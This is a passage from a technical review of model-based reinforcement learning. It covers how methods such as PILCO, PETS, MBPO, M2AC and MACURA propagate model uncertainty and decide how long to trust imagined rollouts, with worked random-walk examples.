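Early in learning, sampled trajectories of the double pendulum split into separate groups, giving two-peaked distributions that the Gaussian described badly. Later, the learned controller kept the trajectories together and the Gaussian fitted well. A wide Gaussian centred near the target has a high expected cost, so the optimiser moves away from policies whose outcomes split. PILCO's forecasts can therefore be poor for most policies, as long as they are good for the policy it finally learns.

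PILCO is slow with large datasets or many state variables. One step of moment matching takes time proportional to n²E²D, where n is the number of data points, E the number of predicted variables and D the number of inputs. The time to fit the Gaussian process grows with n³. Deisenroth and colleagues switched to a sparse approximation after 300 data points. The closed forms also restrict the choice of kernel, policy and cost function.

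### Deep PILCO

*Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models*, by Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen, replaces PILCO's Gaussian process with a neural network that uses dropout. Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units during training. If it stays on during prediction, each random pattern of missing units, called a mask, gives a slightly different network. Gal and colleagues treat these networks as approximate samples from a distribution over plausible models.

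The moments of a neural network's output have no closed form, so Deep PILCO does moment matching by sampling. It represents the state by a set of particles, each with its own dropout mask, which stays the same for the whole rollout. After every step, the algorithm computes the mean and standard deviation of the particles and replaces the particles with new ones drawn from a Gaussian with those values.

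On the cart-pole swing-up, Deep PILCO matched PILCO's cost within 26 trials, slightly more than PILCO needed, and later reached a cost about 25% lower (0.3 against 0.4). Its first 40 trials took 5.85 hours of computation, compared with 20.7 hours for PILCO, but only Deep PILCO ran on a graphics processor. Deep PILCO's running time per iteration does not grow with the number of trials, partly because it trains on only the last ten.

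Gal and colleagues then removed the Gaussian step and passed the particles on unchanged. The forecast improved, reproducing a real split in which the pendulum went clockwise in some runs and anticlockwise in others, but the policy got worse. Even after 100 iterations, the pendulum stayed up for half a second, fell and had to swing up again. With the Gaussian step, the two groups of particles merge into one wide distribution with a high cost and almost no gradient, so the optimiser works on the states before the split.

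### Treating a fixed error as fresh noise

PILCO also has a more serious flaw, even when every distribution is exactly Gaussian. At each step, moment matching averages over all plausible models and adds the resulting variance to the state. It then averages over all of them again at the next step, as if the model error at each step were independent. But the real system is the same throughout, so a model with the wrong drift has the same error in its drift at every step.

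The random walk makes the size of the mistake easy to calculate. Its one-step variance is 0.0001 from noise plus 0.000025 from uncertainty about the drift. If the errors are independent across steps, the variances simply add:

variance after 100 steps = 100 × (0.0001 + 0.000025) = 0.0125

This is a standard deviation of 0.11. If one unknown drift b applies throughout, the state after 100 steps is the starting state plus 100 b plus the noise. Multiplying a quantity by 100 multiplies its variance by 100², so

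variance after 100 steps = 100² × 0.000025 + 100 × 0.0001 = 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26

with a standard deviation of 0.51. The forecast that assumes independence is more than four times too narrow. If the truth is one more draw from the distribution of the members' drifts, its 68% interval contains the truth only about 17% of the time.

The missing variance comes from the covariance between the state and the drift. One step of the recursion is

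Var[s(t+1)] = Var[s(t)] + Var[b] + 2 Cov[s(t), b] + noise variance

A walk with a positive drift is already too far to the right by step t, and the same drift pushes it further, so the covariance between its position and the drift is t × 0.000025. Over 100 steps, the covariance terms add up to 0.2475, which is the difference between the variance with a persistent error (0.26) and with independent errors (0.0125). With independent errors, model uncertainty accounts for a fifth of the variance at every horizon. A persistent error contributes as much variance as the noise after four steps and 25 times as much after 100.

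Deisenroth and Rasmussen acknowledged that PILCO treats model uncertainty much like uncorrelated noise and may therefore underestimate it. They also wrote that moment matching is typically conservative, and that the predictions in their simulations were usually not overconfident. Feedback from the controller is probably part of the reason. In a system s(t+1) = L s(t) + b + noise, the long-run variance due to b is Var[b]/(1 − L)² if b is constant, and Var[b]/(1 − L²) if b is redrawn independently at every step. The ratio of the first to the second is (1 + L)/(1 − L), which is 39 for L = 0.95 but only 3 for L = 0.5, so the underestimate is much smaller when the controller corrects deviations quickly. If the system overcorrects, the independence assumption overestimates the uncertainty instead, and at L = −0.9 it gives a standard deviation more than four times too large.

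Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, tested the case L = 0.95 with 20,000 simulated trajectories, once with a constant random offset and once with an offset that changed at every step. The constant offset produced a much wider spread. Standard propagation gives the same forecast for both, because the two models have the same mean and variance at any single input. Hewing and colleagues relate the difference to the length scale of the Gaussian process. If it is long compared with the distance the rollout covers, the model's error is nearly the same at every step, whereas if it is very short, successive errors are almost independent. They also note that simulations in earlier work, including those of Girard and colleagues, assumed independent errors too. The close match between moment matching and sampling on the Mackey–Glass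 series therefore couldn't have revealed the problem.

Shorter time steps make the underestimate of the variance worse. *The Past Does Matter* (Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart, 2022) studies a system whose state decays towards a resting point that the model estimates only roughly. The long-run variance of the state should equal the variance of that estimate. The independence assumption multiplies it by ah/(2 − ah), where a is the decay rate and h the length of a time step. For ah = 0.05 the factor is 1/39, the same as in Hewing and colleagues' system, and it goes to zero as the steps become shorter. Ridderbusch and colleagues point out that shorter steps often come with denser data, which reduces the model uncertainty and may mask the effect in practice.

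Deep PILCO was meant to avoid this by keeping one network per particle for the whole rollout, which Gal and colleagues name as an advantage over PILCO. But the Gaussian step gives each network a new particle unrelated to the one it produced. In the random walk, a network with a positive drift would no longer be paired with a state too far to the right, so the covariance would vanish and the variance would again be close to 0.0125.

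### Keeping the error tied to the model

Predicting the state at each horizon directly avoids the problem because the input is the known starting state. The survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) notes that the distribution at each horizon is then exactly Gaussian. It adds that this approach requires more complex models, so most controllers chain one-step predictions instead.

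Other methods keep the chain and restore the correlation. A Gaussian process assigns a covariance to the model errors at every pair of steps, which gives a 100 × 100 table for a 100-step rollout. In the random walk all 10,000 entries are 0.000025, and they add up to 0.25. The independence assumption keeps only the 100 entries on the diagonal, which add up to 0.0025. Hewing and colleagues propose three ways of using the whole table:

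- Exact trajectory sampling draws the next state, adds that imagined transition to the training data as if it were real, and then draws the one after. Later steps are thus consistent with earlier ones. The computation grows with the cube of the horizon.
- Function sampling writes the unknown function as a weighted sum of simple functions, such as cosines with random frequencies, and draws the weights once per rollout. This is approximate, but the computation grows only in proportion to the horizon. Ten cosines were enough to match the exact samples in most of their examples, while harder problems typically take hundreds to a few thousand.
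- Linearisation with the full table gives a mean and a variance without sampling. The computation grows with the square of the horizon. It was nearly perfect for an unknown offset, but had large errors when the unknown quantity multiplied the state.

Ridderbusch and colleagues' method also linearises the model at each step and adds the missing covariance. They compared it with trajectories from 5,000 sampled functions on a one-dimensional system with nine data points. The variance it predicted was slightly too small, while the standard method's was far off. When the starting state lay near an unstable point and the trajectories split towards two stable points, their method followed only one of them.

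Whole sampled functions can follow both. They also suit safety problems, where a controller has to respect a constraint, such as a minimum distance from a wall, whatever the true dynamics are. Assuming the worst model error at each step, a common alternative, is too conservative. In the system with L = −0.9, a constant offset b moves the state by at most b, and the state settles at 0.53 b. An offset that may switch sign at every step can drive the state to 10 b, although no single model would do this. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues therefore draw a finite number of functions and choose actions that keep the state within the constraints under all of them (*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, 2025).

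They prove how many functions are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, one of the samples lies within ε of the true function everywhere if their number is at least

N = log(δ/2) / log(1 − e^(−(C + φ)))

where C grows with the distance between the true function and the model's mean, and φ grows as the tolerance ε shrinks. For δ = 0.05, N is 546 if C + φ = 5 and about 81,000 if C + φ = 10. The controller then adds a worst-case margin only for the remaining error ε and the noise. The proof requires the true function to be as smooth as the kernel implies, with a known limit on its size. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same idea while the agent is still learning, and describes its own bound on the number of samples as a conservative worst case.

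Sampling loses PILCO's closed-form moments and the noise-free gradients that come with them, but it works with any model from which one can draw whole functions. Each member of a probabilistic ensemble is already such a function. Chua and colleagues either redraw the member at every step (TS1) or keep the same one throughout (TS-infinity), and these options correspond to the two variances above.

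## Sampling trajectories from an ensemble

Trajectory sampling, which Chua and colleagues introduced for probabilistic ensembles, simulates a set of rollouts instead of propagating a mean and variance. The distribution of simulated states at each step is the forecast, so it does not have to be Gaussian and no integral has to be solved in closed form. How fast the states spread out depends on which ensemble member predicts each step.

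### The particle algorithm

Chua and colleagues call their agent PETS, for probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling. It has no learned policy. Each time it has to act, it plans with the model:

1. Propose many candidate action sequences, each as long as the planning horizon.
2. For each candidate, make 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and give each particle one of the five ensemble members.
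3. Feed each particle and the first action to the particle's member, and draw the next state from the Gaussian that the member returns. Repeat with the following actions up to the horizon.
4. Add up the reward along each particle's trajectory and average the totals. This is the candidate's score.
5. Draw new candidates close to the best ones and score them in the same way, for several rounds.
6. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, observe the real next state, and start again.

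After each trial, PETS adds the recorded transitions to its data and retrains the ensemble. Step 5 uses the cross-entropy method to search for actions. On half-cheetah, with the real simulator in place of the model, five rounds of this method with 500 candidates each did much better than 2,500 candidates drawn at random. With 20 particles per candidate, a search of that size takes 50,000 rollouts for a single action, which is why each candidate gets so few particles.

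### Redrawing the member or keeping it

In TS1, each particle draws a new ensemble member at random at every step, while in TS-infinity it keeps the same member for the whole rollout.

TS1 treats model errors as independent from step to step, as PILCO's moment matching does. TS-infinity treats them as persistent, which Chua and colleagues justify by assuming that the real dynamics don't change over time.

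In the random walk, suppose the five drifts are evenly spaced at −0.0071, −0.0035, 0, 0.0035 and 0.0071, which gives the standard deviation of 0.005 used so far. After 100 steps, the TS-infinity particles form five clusters, centred on −0.71, −0.35, 0, 0.35 and 0.71. The noise gives each cluster a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation over all particles is 0.51, the value for a persistent error. A TS1 particle uses each member about 20 times, so the drifts mostly cancel. The TS1 particles form a single cluster with a standard deviation of 0.11, the value for independent errors.

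The difference matters if there is a wall at 0.3. The real system ends up beyond that point in about 0.1% of runs, while TS1 predicts 0.4% and TS-infinity predicts 34%. As a forecast, 34% is reasonable, because an agent with only these five models cannot rule out the two that drift to the right. But an agent that learns from the rollouts as if they were real experience would learn to avoid a wall that the real system almost never reaches.

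With TS-infinity, the spread at any step can also be split into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The average variance among particles with the same member estimates the aleatoric part, and the variance of the members' average positions estimates the epistemic part. After 100 steps of the random walk, these are 0.01 and 0.25. With only four particles per member, noise in the averages inflates the epistemic estimate, doubling it at the first step of the random walk but adding only 1% by the hundredth. This calculation doesn't work for TS1 because its particles don't stay with one member.

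### How the schemes compared

Chua and colleagues tested both variants against three alternatives. For the random walk, where the real spread after 100 steps is 0.10, the five schemes give:

| Scheme | What enters the next step | Standard deviation after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | One state, the average prediction of all members | 0 |
| Moment matching | Draws from one Gaussian with the mean and variance of all predictions | 0.11 |
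| Distribution sampling | For each particle, a draw from a Gaussian with the mean and variance of the members' predictions for it | 0.11 |
| TS1 | For each particle, a draw from a random member | 0.11 |
| TS-infinity | For each particle, a draw from its own member | 0.51 |

Moment matching, distribution sampling and TS1 agree here because the random walk is linear. They differ when trajectories split into two groups, as when a pole can fall either way. Moment matching merges the groups into one Gaussian. Distribution sampling keeps a split caused by noise but smooths over one caused by disagreement between ensemble members. TS1 can keep both kinds of split.

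The tests covered cart-pole (4 state variables and 1 action variable), reaching and pushing with a simulated PR2 robot arm (14 and 7), and half-cheetah (17 and 6). The type of model mattered more than the propagation scheme, and the more advanced schemes brought only minor improvements. Moment matching was competitive on the low-dimensional tasks but unreliable on half-cheetah. Moment matching with a Gaussian process model slightly beat PETS on cart-pole, but it took too much computation for the larger tasks.

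One likely reason for the small differences is that PETS scores a plan by its average reward. In the random walk, the average position is zero under both TS1 and TS-infinity, so any reward that is linear in position gives both the same score. Only a nonlinear reward, such as a penalty for hitting a wall, gives them different scores. Half-cheetah mostly rewards forward speed, so its reward is close to linear. PETS also replans after every action, so errors late in a rollout have limited effect.

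Propagating some uncertainty did help in two situations. On half-cheetah, planning with deterministic propagation did badly when the horizon was too long, while planning with particles was robust. Chua and colleagues explain that as the particles drift apart, the average reward of distant steps depends less and less on the chosen actions, so the planner chooses actions mainly for their effect on the steps it can predict. On cart-pole, they added noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the action range, and only methods that propagated uncertainty then performed generally consistently.

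However, PETS did not replace PILCO's way of training a policy. Chua and colleagues' first attempts to pass gradients back through the sampled rollouts failed, and they suspect the gradients were chaotic.

### Model error that looks like noise

Dyna-style methods typically use TS1, as Frauenknecht and colleagues note. MBPO, for example, picks a random member at every step. For short rollouts the choice makes little difference. After five steps of the random walk, the standard deviation is 0.025 with TS1 and 0.034 with TS-infinity, compared with 0.022 in the real system. Picking a new member at each step also prevents the agent from exploiting one member's mistakes for an entire rollout.

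TS-infinity gives these methods little benefit because they store a rollout as separate transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state. The model-free agent then trains on these transitions in random order, without a record of which member produced them. This can mislead the agent. After 100 steps of the random walk, nearly every TS-infinity particle near 0.7 belongs to the member with the largest drift. An agent that trains on these transitions learns to expect a push to the right there, although the real system has none.

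The drawback of TS1 is that epistemic uncertainty enters the data as if it were process noise. The agent observes only the sampled state, so it can't distinguish the two. In the random walk, the one-step variance in its training data is 25% too high.

The 25% increase assumes constant drifts, which are a favourable case for TS1. Frauenknecht and colleagues rolled out a trained ensemble on the random walk and found that TS1 significantly overestimated the randomness of the system, probably because the members of a trained ensemble disagree more where they have less data. If the standard deviation of their means rises to 0.02, the variance per step is 0.0005, and 100 such steps give a spread of 0.22, more than twice the real one. The wider spread then takes more rollouts into regions with little data, where the disagreement is larger still. The distortion should be worst early in training and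 shrink as the agent collects data.

### One member per rollout

Ni and colleagues keep one ensemble member for each rollout in their algorithm NEUBAY, which learns from a fixed dataset without further access to the environment. They treat the ensemble as a sample of environments that fit the data, and look for the policy π that maximises

average over models m of J(π, m)

where J(π, m) is the expected return of π when the environment follows m from start to finish. Redrawing the member would replace this average over several environments with the return in one environment whose dynamics change at random at every step.

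The difference matters because NEUBAY's policy has a memory. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a two-armed slot machine that the agent plays 100 times. One arm pays out half the time. The dataset contains no plays of the other arm, and the ensemble members disagree about it roughly ten times as much. A policy trained on the different members learned to try the unknown arm and then settle on the better one. When the unknown arm was better, this policy clearly beat one trained with a strong uncertainty penalty, which never tried that arm. When the unknown arm was worse, the first policy lost a little reward by trying it.

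A policy can learn about an unknown arm during a rollout only if the ensemble member stays fixed. Suppose five members give the arm winning chances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the member is redrawn at every play, the arm wins half the time regardless of earlier results, so the policy learns nothing by trying it. With a fixed member, a few plays give a good idea of the arm's winning chance. A policy that knew this chance from the start would win 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% for one that never tries the arm.

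Similarly, a policy with memory could estimate the random walk's drift from the first 16 steps, with a standard error of 0.0025, and then steer against it. Dyna-style agents that store separate transitions and have no memory can't do this. However, a fixed member's errors persist, so Ni and colleagues cut off rollouts that become too uncertain.

### Measuring noise and ignorance while planning

PETS estimates both kinds of uncertainty but chooses actions only by average reward. Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, keep the two apart during planning, using a method they call PETSUS. It runs TS1 particles as PETS does, and alongside them one more trajectory that follows the mean prediction. At each step it computes:

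- **Aleatoric variance:** the average, over all particles, of the variance that the particle's member predicts.
- **Epistemic variance:** the variance of the members' predicted means plus the variance of their predicted variances, with every member starting from the mean state.

The method uses the mean trajectory because comparing members that start from different particles would count the effect of noise as disagreement. One weakness is that the sum combines a variance of variances with a variance of means, which have different units, so their relative weight depends on how the state is scaled.

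Both quantities describe a single step. In the random walk they are 0.0001 and 0.000025 at every step, so they don't show how far the forecast has spread. They do show how noisy and how unfamiliar the regions along a plan are. The RAZER planner adds a penalty proportional to the square root of the aleatoric variance at each step and subtracts a bonus proportional to the square root of the epistemic variance, so it avoids noise but seeks out states from which the model can learn.

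Vlastelica and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze where the agent has to cross lava to reach a goal. It can take a long bridge with walls, a shorter one without walls, or the shortest one, where strong gusts of wind occur at random. The agent explored much more with the epistemic bonus than without it, when it found one way across and kept using it, so its model learned little about the rest of the maze. An agent that sought out any kind of uncertainty could get stuck at the windy bridge, since more data won't make the gusts predictable.

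PETS and RAZER then used the same well-trained model. PETS succeeded in only 58% of runs because it sometimes risked crossing the windy bridge. With a larger aleatoric penalty, RAZER's success rate rose to 96%, but with a very large penalty the agent moved only slowly. Two of the other three test environments used noisy copies of the real simulator instead of a learned ensemble. Those tests support penalising noise but don't show that the method separates noise from epistemic uncertainty.

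RAZER can also enforce a safety limit. It fits a Gaussian to the particles at each step, calculates the probability that the state lies in a forbidden region, and heavily penalises any plan where this probability exceeds a threshold. Because the particles come from TS1, this calculation assumes independent errors. In the random walk, the probability would be about 0.4% for the wall at 0.3, so a persistent model error could cause a crash that the limit was meant to prevent.

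### Feeding back the ensemble mean

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) added uncertainty estimates to their Robotic World Model in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*. The new version, RWM-U, has one recurrent network with two layers of 256 units, followed by five small output networks, or heads. Each head learns from its own bootstrapped data and predicts a mean and a variance for the next observation. During a rollout, the model feeds the average of the five means back into the shared network, so all heads continue from the same history. The variance of the five means is the epistemic uncertainty u.

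The policy trains on imagined rollouts of 100 steps with the modified reward

reward − λu

so it earns less wherever the heads disagree. On the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1, the penalty weight λ had a large effect. With λ of 0.5 or less, the policies earned high imagined rewards by exploiting model errors and then fell or collided with things. With λ of 2 or more, the robots mostly stood still. A value of 1 worked well.

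Li and colleagues ran policies trained this way on a real ANYmal D. The best one, trained on 800,000 simulated and 200,000 real transitions, had a normalised score of 0.91, compared with 0.79 for the policy that had collected the data and 0.88 for a model-free policy trained in a carefully tuned simulator. When 600,000 of the million transitions were real, the score fell to 0.59. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of risky behaviour in the real data, which the model needs in order to learn what failure looks like.

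They also report that u closely followed the actual prediction error over a rollout on ANYmal D, and describe RWM-U as propagating uncertainty over long horizons. But u doesn't accumulate across steps, because all heads start each step from the same state and u measures only their disagreement about that step. It can grow along a rollout only if the predicted states move to where the heads disagree more. In the random walk, the standard deviation of the five means is 0.005 at every step. If the five drifts are random draws around zero, their average is typically off by 0.005/√5 = 0.0022, so after 100 steps the rollout is off by 0.22, but the reported uncertainty is the same as at the first step.

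Feeding back the mean also removes process noise from the dynamics. In the random walk, all rollouts from one state would end at the same point instead of spreading out by 0.1. This probably matters little on ANYmal D, where the model's aleatoric estimate stayed low. Sharing the recurrent network saves computation, but any mistake in its features affects all five heads and may not show up as disagreement.

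*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same recurrent model with five heads and compares it with a single head that makes ten predictions with different dropout masks. The paper uses the variance to decide where to end a rollout, which only requires knowing whether the current step is unreliable.

### Models that predict in a latent space

The methods above assume that the agent can observe the state, at least as a list of sensor readings. An agent that sees only camera images must infer the state. A latent-state model compresses the images and actions so far into a vector, the latent state, and rolls out future latent states instead of future images.

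The Dreamer family of agents uses a common design called the recurrent state-space model (RSSM). *ELVIS* (2026) describes its latent state as having a deterministic part that summarises the history and a random part that captures aleatoric uncertainty. At each step of a rollout, the model updates the deterministic part, predicts a distribution for the random part, and samples from it. A standard RSSM works well, but it is a single model rather than an ensemble, so it has no estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

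Becker and Neumann (2022), in *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to a flaw in how RSSMs learn. During training, a second network infers each latent state only from the images up to that moment. If a later image shows that an earlier inference was wrong, training can't correct that inference, so the model has to learn that the unlikely transition can happen. In their example, a person says that a box contains a hamster, and then a cat jumps out. A learner who can't revise the earlier belief concludes that hamsters sometimes turn into cats, rather than that the person lied.

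One experiment used 1,000 sequences of 50 steps from a linear system with four latent variables and a known transition variance of 0.01. RSSM training greatly overestimated the variance. Training with smoothing, which also uses later observations, recovered the correct variance and estimated the dynamics about ten times more accurately. The excess noise in an RSSM resembles the noise in TS1 rollouts, but it comes from inference rather than disagreement between models.

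Becker and Neumann argue that the excess noise helps the agent by keeping the model from being overconfident, which compensates for the missing epistemic uncertainty. When they added smoothing to an RSSM, the agents did worse on simulated control tasks, and adding dropout as a source of epistemic uncertainty didn't help. They then designed the Variational Recurrent Kalman Network (VRKN), whose locally linear latent dynamics allow smoothing in closed form. The VRKN matched the RSSM when it used dropout but did worse without it.

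These results are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. Dropout helped the VRKN but not the smoothed RSSM, so the architecture matters too. On the control tasks, Becker and Neumann compared rewards but did not measure whether the noise estimates were too high.

The RSSM's flaw did show when the tasks were uncertain. Becker and Neumann added noise to the actions, hid parts of the images, or showed the agent only one image every four to eight steps. The VRKN agents did better in all these settings. When images are missing, an RSSM attributes all the error since the last image to the most recent transition, whereas smoothing spreads it over all the transitions in between.

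### Disagreement in a latent space

An ensemble is easy to add to a latent-state model, since several networks can predict the next latent state from the same current one. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the agent Plan2Explore uses the disagreement between such predictions as a reward, so it explores where its model is most uncertain. The resulting model isn't specific to one task and can adapt quickly to new goals.

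But agreement between latent predictions is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between predictions of a physical state. *Biased Dreams* (2026), a paper on the limits of this approach, notes that researchers typically take it as evidence that the latent dynamics match the real ones. It shows only that the members have learned the same transition between latent states, and the encoder determines what those states contain. If an encoder maps images of an icy floor and a dry floor to the same latent state, all members may agree on the next one even when the real robot slips.

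*EpicWorldModel* (2026) feeds several random noise vectors to a single predictor, treats the resulting predictions as an ensemble, and uses their variance to guide exploration. For a fully observed system, this would measure the wrong quantity. Even with a perfect model of the random walk, the samples would have a standard deviation of 0.01 at every step, and no exploration could reduce it. The method makes more sense when the agent sees only part of its surroundings, because the randomness in its predictions may then represent something it hasn't looked at yet, such as what is behind a door, and looking would remove it. The variance alone doesn't distinguish this kind of uncertainty from randomness that exploration can't reduce.

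## Stopping a rollout when the model becomes unsure

Ensemble disagreement can also determine how long a rollout should be. Every Dyna-style method needs a rule for rollout length, because short rollouts stay close to states the agent has already visited and long ones drift away from the real environment's behavior. MBPO set the length by a schedule rather than by disagreement.

### Branched rollouts

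Many earlier methods began each rollout in the first state of the task. To learn about step 800 of a 1,000-step running task, the model had to predict 800 steps ahead. Compounding error made that hopeless, so researchers tested these methods on shortened tasks. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner and colleagues instead used what they call branched rollouts, which start from states drawn at random from all the recorded real data and follow the current policy in the model for k steps. Real data already cover every part of the task, so k can be small.

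MBPO uses an ensemble of seven models and makes 400 branched rollouts for every real environment step. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free algorithm, then trains on the stored transitions, with 20 to 40 updates per real step. Without a model, that many updates usually make learning unstable. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC alone did after 3 million.

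### What the return bound justifies

Janner and colleagues bound the gap between the return in a branched rollout and the return in the real environment. The bound uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Let ε_m be the model's average one-step error on data from the old policy, ε_π the largest change in the policy's action probabilities since then, and r_max the largest possible reward. After collecting terms, their bound is

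real return ≥ branched return − 2 r_max/(1 − γ) × [ γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ) + 2ε_π + k(ε_m + 2ε_π) ]

The first term in the brackets falls as k grows, because a longer branch contains more of the new policy's behaviour, while the last term rises because model errors add up. One more step lowers the first term by γ^k ε_π and raises the last by ε_m + 2ε_π, which is always at least twice as much. Taken literally, this means the best rollout length is zero, as Janner and colleagues point out.

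They blame the term ε_m + 2ε_π, which assumes the worst about how the model copes with a changed policy. To check this, they trained models on one policy's data, went on improving the policy and measured the model's error along the way. The error rose as the policy changed, but it rose more slowly for models with more training data. If ε_m′ is the model's actual error under the current policy, the brackets become

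γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ) + k ε_m′

An extra step now helps when γ^k ε_π is larger than ε_m′. With γ = 0.99, the best length is 69 steps if the model's error is half the policy shift, 11 steps if it is nine tenths of it, and zero if the two are equal.

So the bound justifies using a model for some number of steps when the model's error is smaller than the change in the policy since the data were collected. But ε_m′ is hard to measure while the policy is changing, so the bound can't be used to set the number of steps. The guarantee is also weak. With ε_π = 0.01, ε_m′ = 0.005 and 69-step branches, the real return could be 169 r_max below the branched return, and the range of possible returns is only 200 r_max wide.

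In practice, Janner and colleagues set the length by hand for each task. An epoch is 1,000 real steps.

| Task | Rollout length |
|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, Walker2d, inverted pendulum | 1 throughout |
| Hopper | 1 up to epoch 20, then rising to 15 at epoch 100 |
| Ant | 1 up to epoch 20, then rising to 25 at epoch 100 |
| Humanoid | 1 up to epoch 20, then rising to 25 at epoch 300 |

On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit of the full schedule. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than short ones, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning.

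### From when to where

A timetable for rollout length treats the model as equally good everywhere at any given moment. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, argue that we should ask where to trust it. They trained an ensemble on data from a controller bringing a simulated pendulum upright ten times, which traces a spiral in the plane of angle and velocity. The model's error was low along the spiral and grew with distance from it. A rollout that starts on the spiral may follow it for a long time or leave it at once, depending on the policy, so any fixed length is too short for some rollouts and too long for others.

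*Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2020) introduced M2AC (masked model-based actor-critic). At each step of a batch of rollouts, M2AC scores the uncertainty of every imagined transition and keeps only those with the lowest scores. With ten-step rollouts, it keeps 45% of the batch at the first step and 5% at the tenth. The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence (a measure of how much one distribution differs from another) between the prediction of the ensemble member that generated the transition and a single Gaussian that merges the other members' predictions.

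The idea rests on an imaginary hybrid rollout that follows the model until it reaches an untrusted state and the real environment from then on. Pan and colleagues prove that its return differs from the real one by at most

2 r_max/(1 − γ) × ε × [ w(0) + γ w(1) + γ² w(2) + … ]

where ε is the largest model error among trusted state-action pairs and w(t) is the probability that the rollout is still in the model at step t. Nobody can measure ε, so M2AC controls the share of transitions it keeps instead.

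The version that worked best doesn't match this theory. It continues past a rejected transition and stores any later one that scores well, whereas the hybrid rollout in the proof permanently stops using the model at the first untrusted state. Pan and colleagues found that continuing gave a richer set of training data than stopping did. That makes sense for an agent that learns from separate transitions, since an accurate prediction is useful even if it follows a poor one. The main concern in the NeurIPS *Meta Review* (2020), which summarizes the reviewers' opinions, was a wide gap between theory and implementation.

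M2AC made longer rollouts usable. With single-step rollouts, it scored about the same as MBPO on standard tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. At four, seven and ten steps, MBPO got worse quickly, while M2AC could benefit from the extra length. Pan and colleagues also added random noise to the agent's actions. On HalfCheetah, rollout length had little effect on M2AC even at the highest noise level. On noisy versions of Walker2d, a two-legged robot, M2AC's returns fell as rollouts got longer, but MBPO learned almost nothing.

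Ranking keeps the same share of each batch however good or bad the model is, so early in training it can keep bad transitions because the rest are worse. The score is also unstable because it depends on which ensemble member M2AC happens to draw. In the earlier example, one member predicts a mean of 1.0 with variance 0.04 and the other predicts 1.4 with variance 0.08. For the same state and action, the score is 1.10 if M2AC draws the first member and 2.15 if it draws the second.

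### MACURA's threshold

MACURA, the algorithm of Frauenknecht and colleagues, replaces the ranking with a threshold and the score with a symmetric one. For each pair of ensemble members e and f, it constructs a Gaussian between them with mean m and variance V:

1/V = ½ (1/σe² + 1/σf²)

m = V × ½ (μe/σe² + μf/σf²)

D(e, f) = ½ KL(member e, between) + ½ KL(member f, between)

The disagreement u is the average over all pairs of D, the geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence. D has a closed form, which matters because MACURA computes it for every imagined transition. In the two-member example, the Gaussian between them has mean 1.13 and variance 0.053, and u is 0.45 regardless of the members' order. If both members predict the same variance σ², D reduces to (μe − μf)²/(8σ²), so the same gap between the means gives a smaller u where the environment is noisier.

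On the pendulum, a map of u closely resembled the map of the model's true error. M2AC's score was much noisier and was low around the upright position, where the true error was high.

The threshold κ comes from the model's own recent behaviour:

1. Start a few hundred rollouts from recorded states and compute u for the first step of each.
2. Take the 95th percentile of these values. The states are in the training data, so this is roughly the highest disagreement to expect on familiar ground.
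3. Average this percentile over all rounds of rollouts so far and multiply by a factor ξ, which the user sets. The result is κ.
4. Continue each rollout while u is below κ, for at most ten steps, and throw away the transition that crosses the threshold.

A rollout may stop at its first step and contribute no data, so the amount of data varies. MACURA runs fewer SAC updates when there is less of it.

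The reason for the cap of ten steps is in the theory. Let Δ be the largest total variation distance between the model and the environment anywhere in the trusted region. Both start from the same state and follow the same policy, and the comparison ends when either leaves the region. For n steps,

real return ≥ model return − 2 r_max Δ × (1 + 2γ + 3γ² + … + nγ^(n−1))

Unlike MBPO's bound, this one has no term for the policy shift, because the same policy acts on both sides, and it requires the model to be accurate only inside the region. However, it covers the return of the rollout, not of the whole task, and its penalty grows with the square of the rollout length. Without discounting, the penalty is n(n + 1)Δ r_max, while the return is between 0 and n r_max, since rewards are positive here. The bound is therefore informative only if Δ is below 1/(n + 1), which is 9% for ten steps and 1% for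 100. In the random walk, a member with a drift of 0.005 has a Δ of 0.20, so the bound is uninformative from the fifth step on.

To turn the theorem into an algorithm, MACURA replaces the unknown Δ with u. It also checks only whether the model's trajectory has left the region, because it is unknown when the real system would have left.

### How MACURA performed

On five MuJoCo tasks, MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO and M2AC in most cases, and its final performance was often better than SAC's. The gains were largest on Humanoid and Ant, which have the most state variables. On Walker2d, MACURA's average rollout was shorter than one step at first and grew as the model improved, while MBPO's stayed at one step and M2AC's at a constant length.

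Part of MACURA's lead comes from exploration. In the main comparison, MACURA added pink noise (random variation that carries over from one action to the next) to its actions, while the other two model-based methods acted without noise. When Frauenknecht and colleagues gave MBPO the same noise, it kept up with MACURA on some tasks, but only with MBPO's hand-tuned schedule. Without noise in any of the three methods, MACURA was still best on most tasks. The comparison with M2AC is less reliable because it had no public code, so the researchers wrote their own version, which was often unstable even though they tuned it more than the other methods.

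Their tests on Humanoid show more directly that the stopping rule matters:

- With M2AC's ranking in place of the threshold, performance dropped substantially.
- With M2AC's score in place of u, learning diverged.
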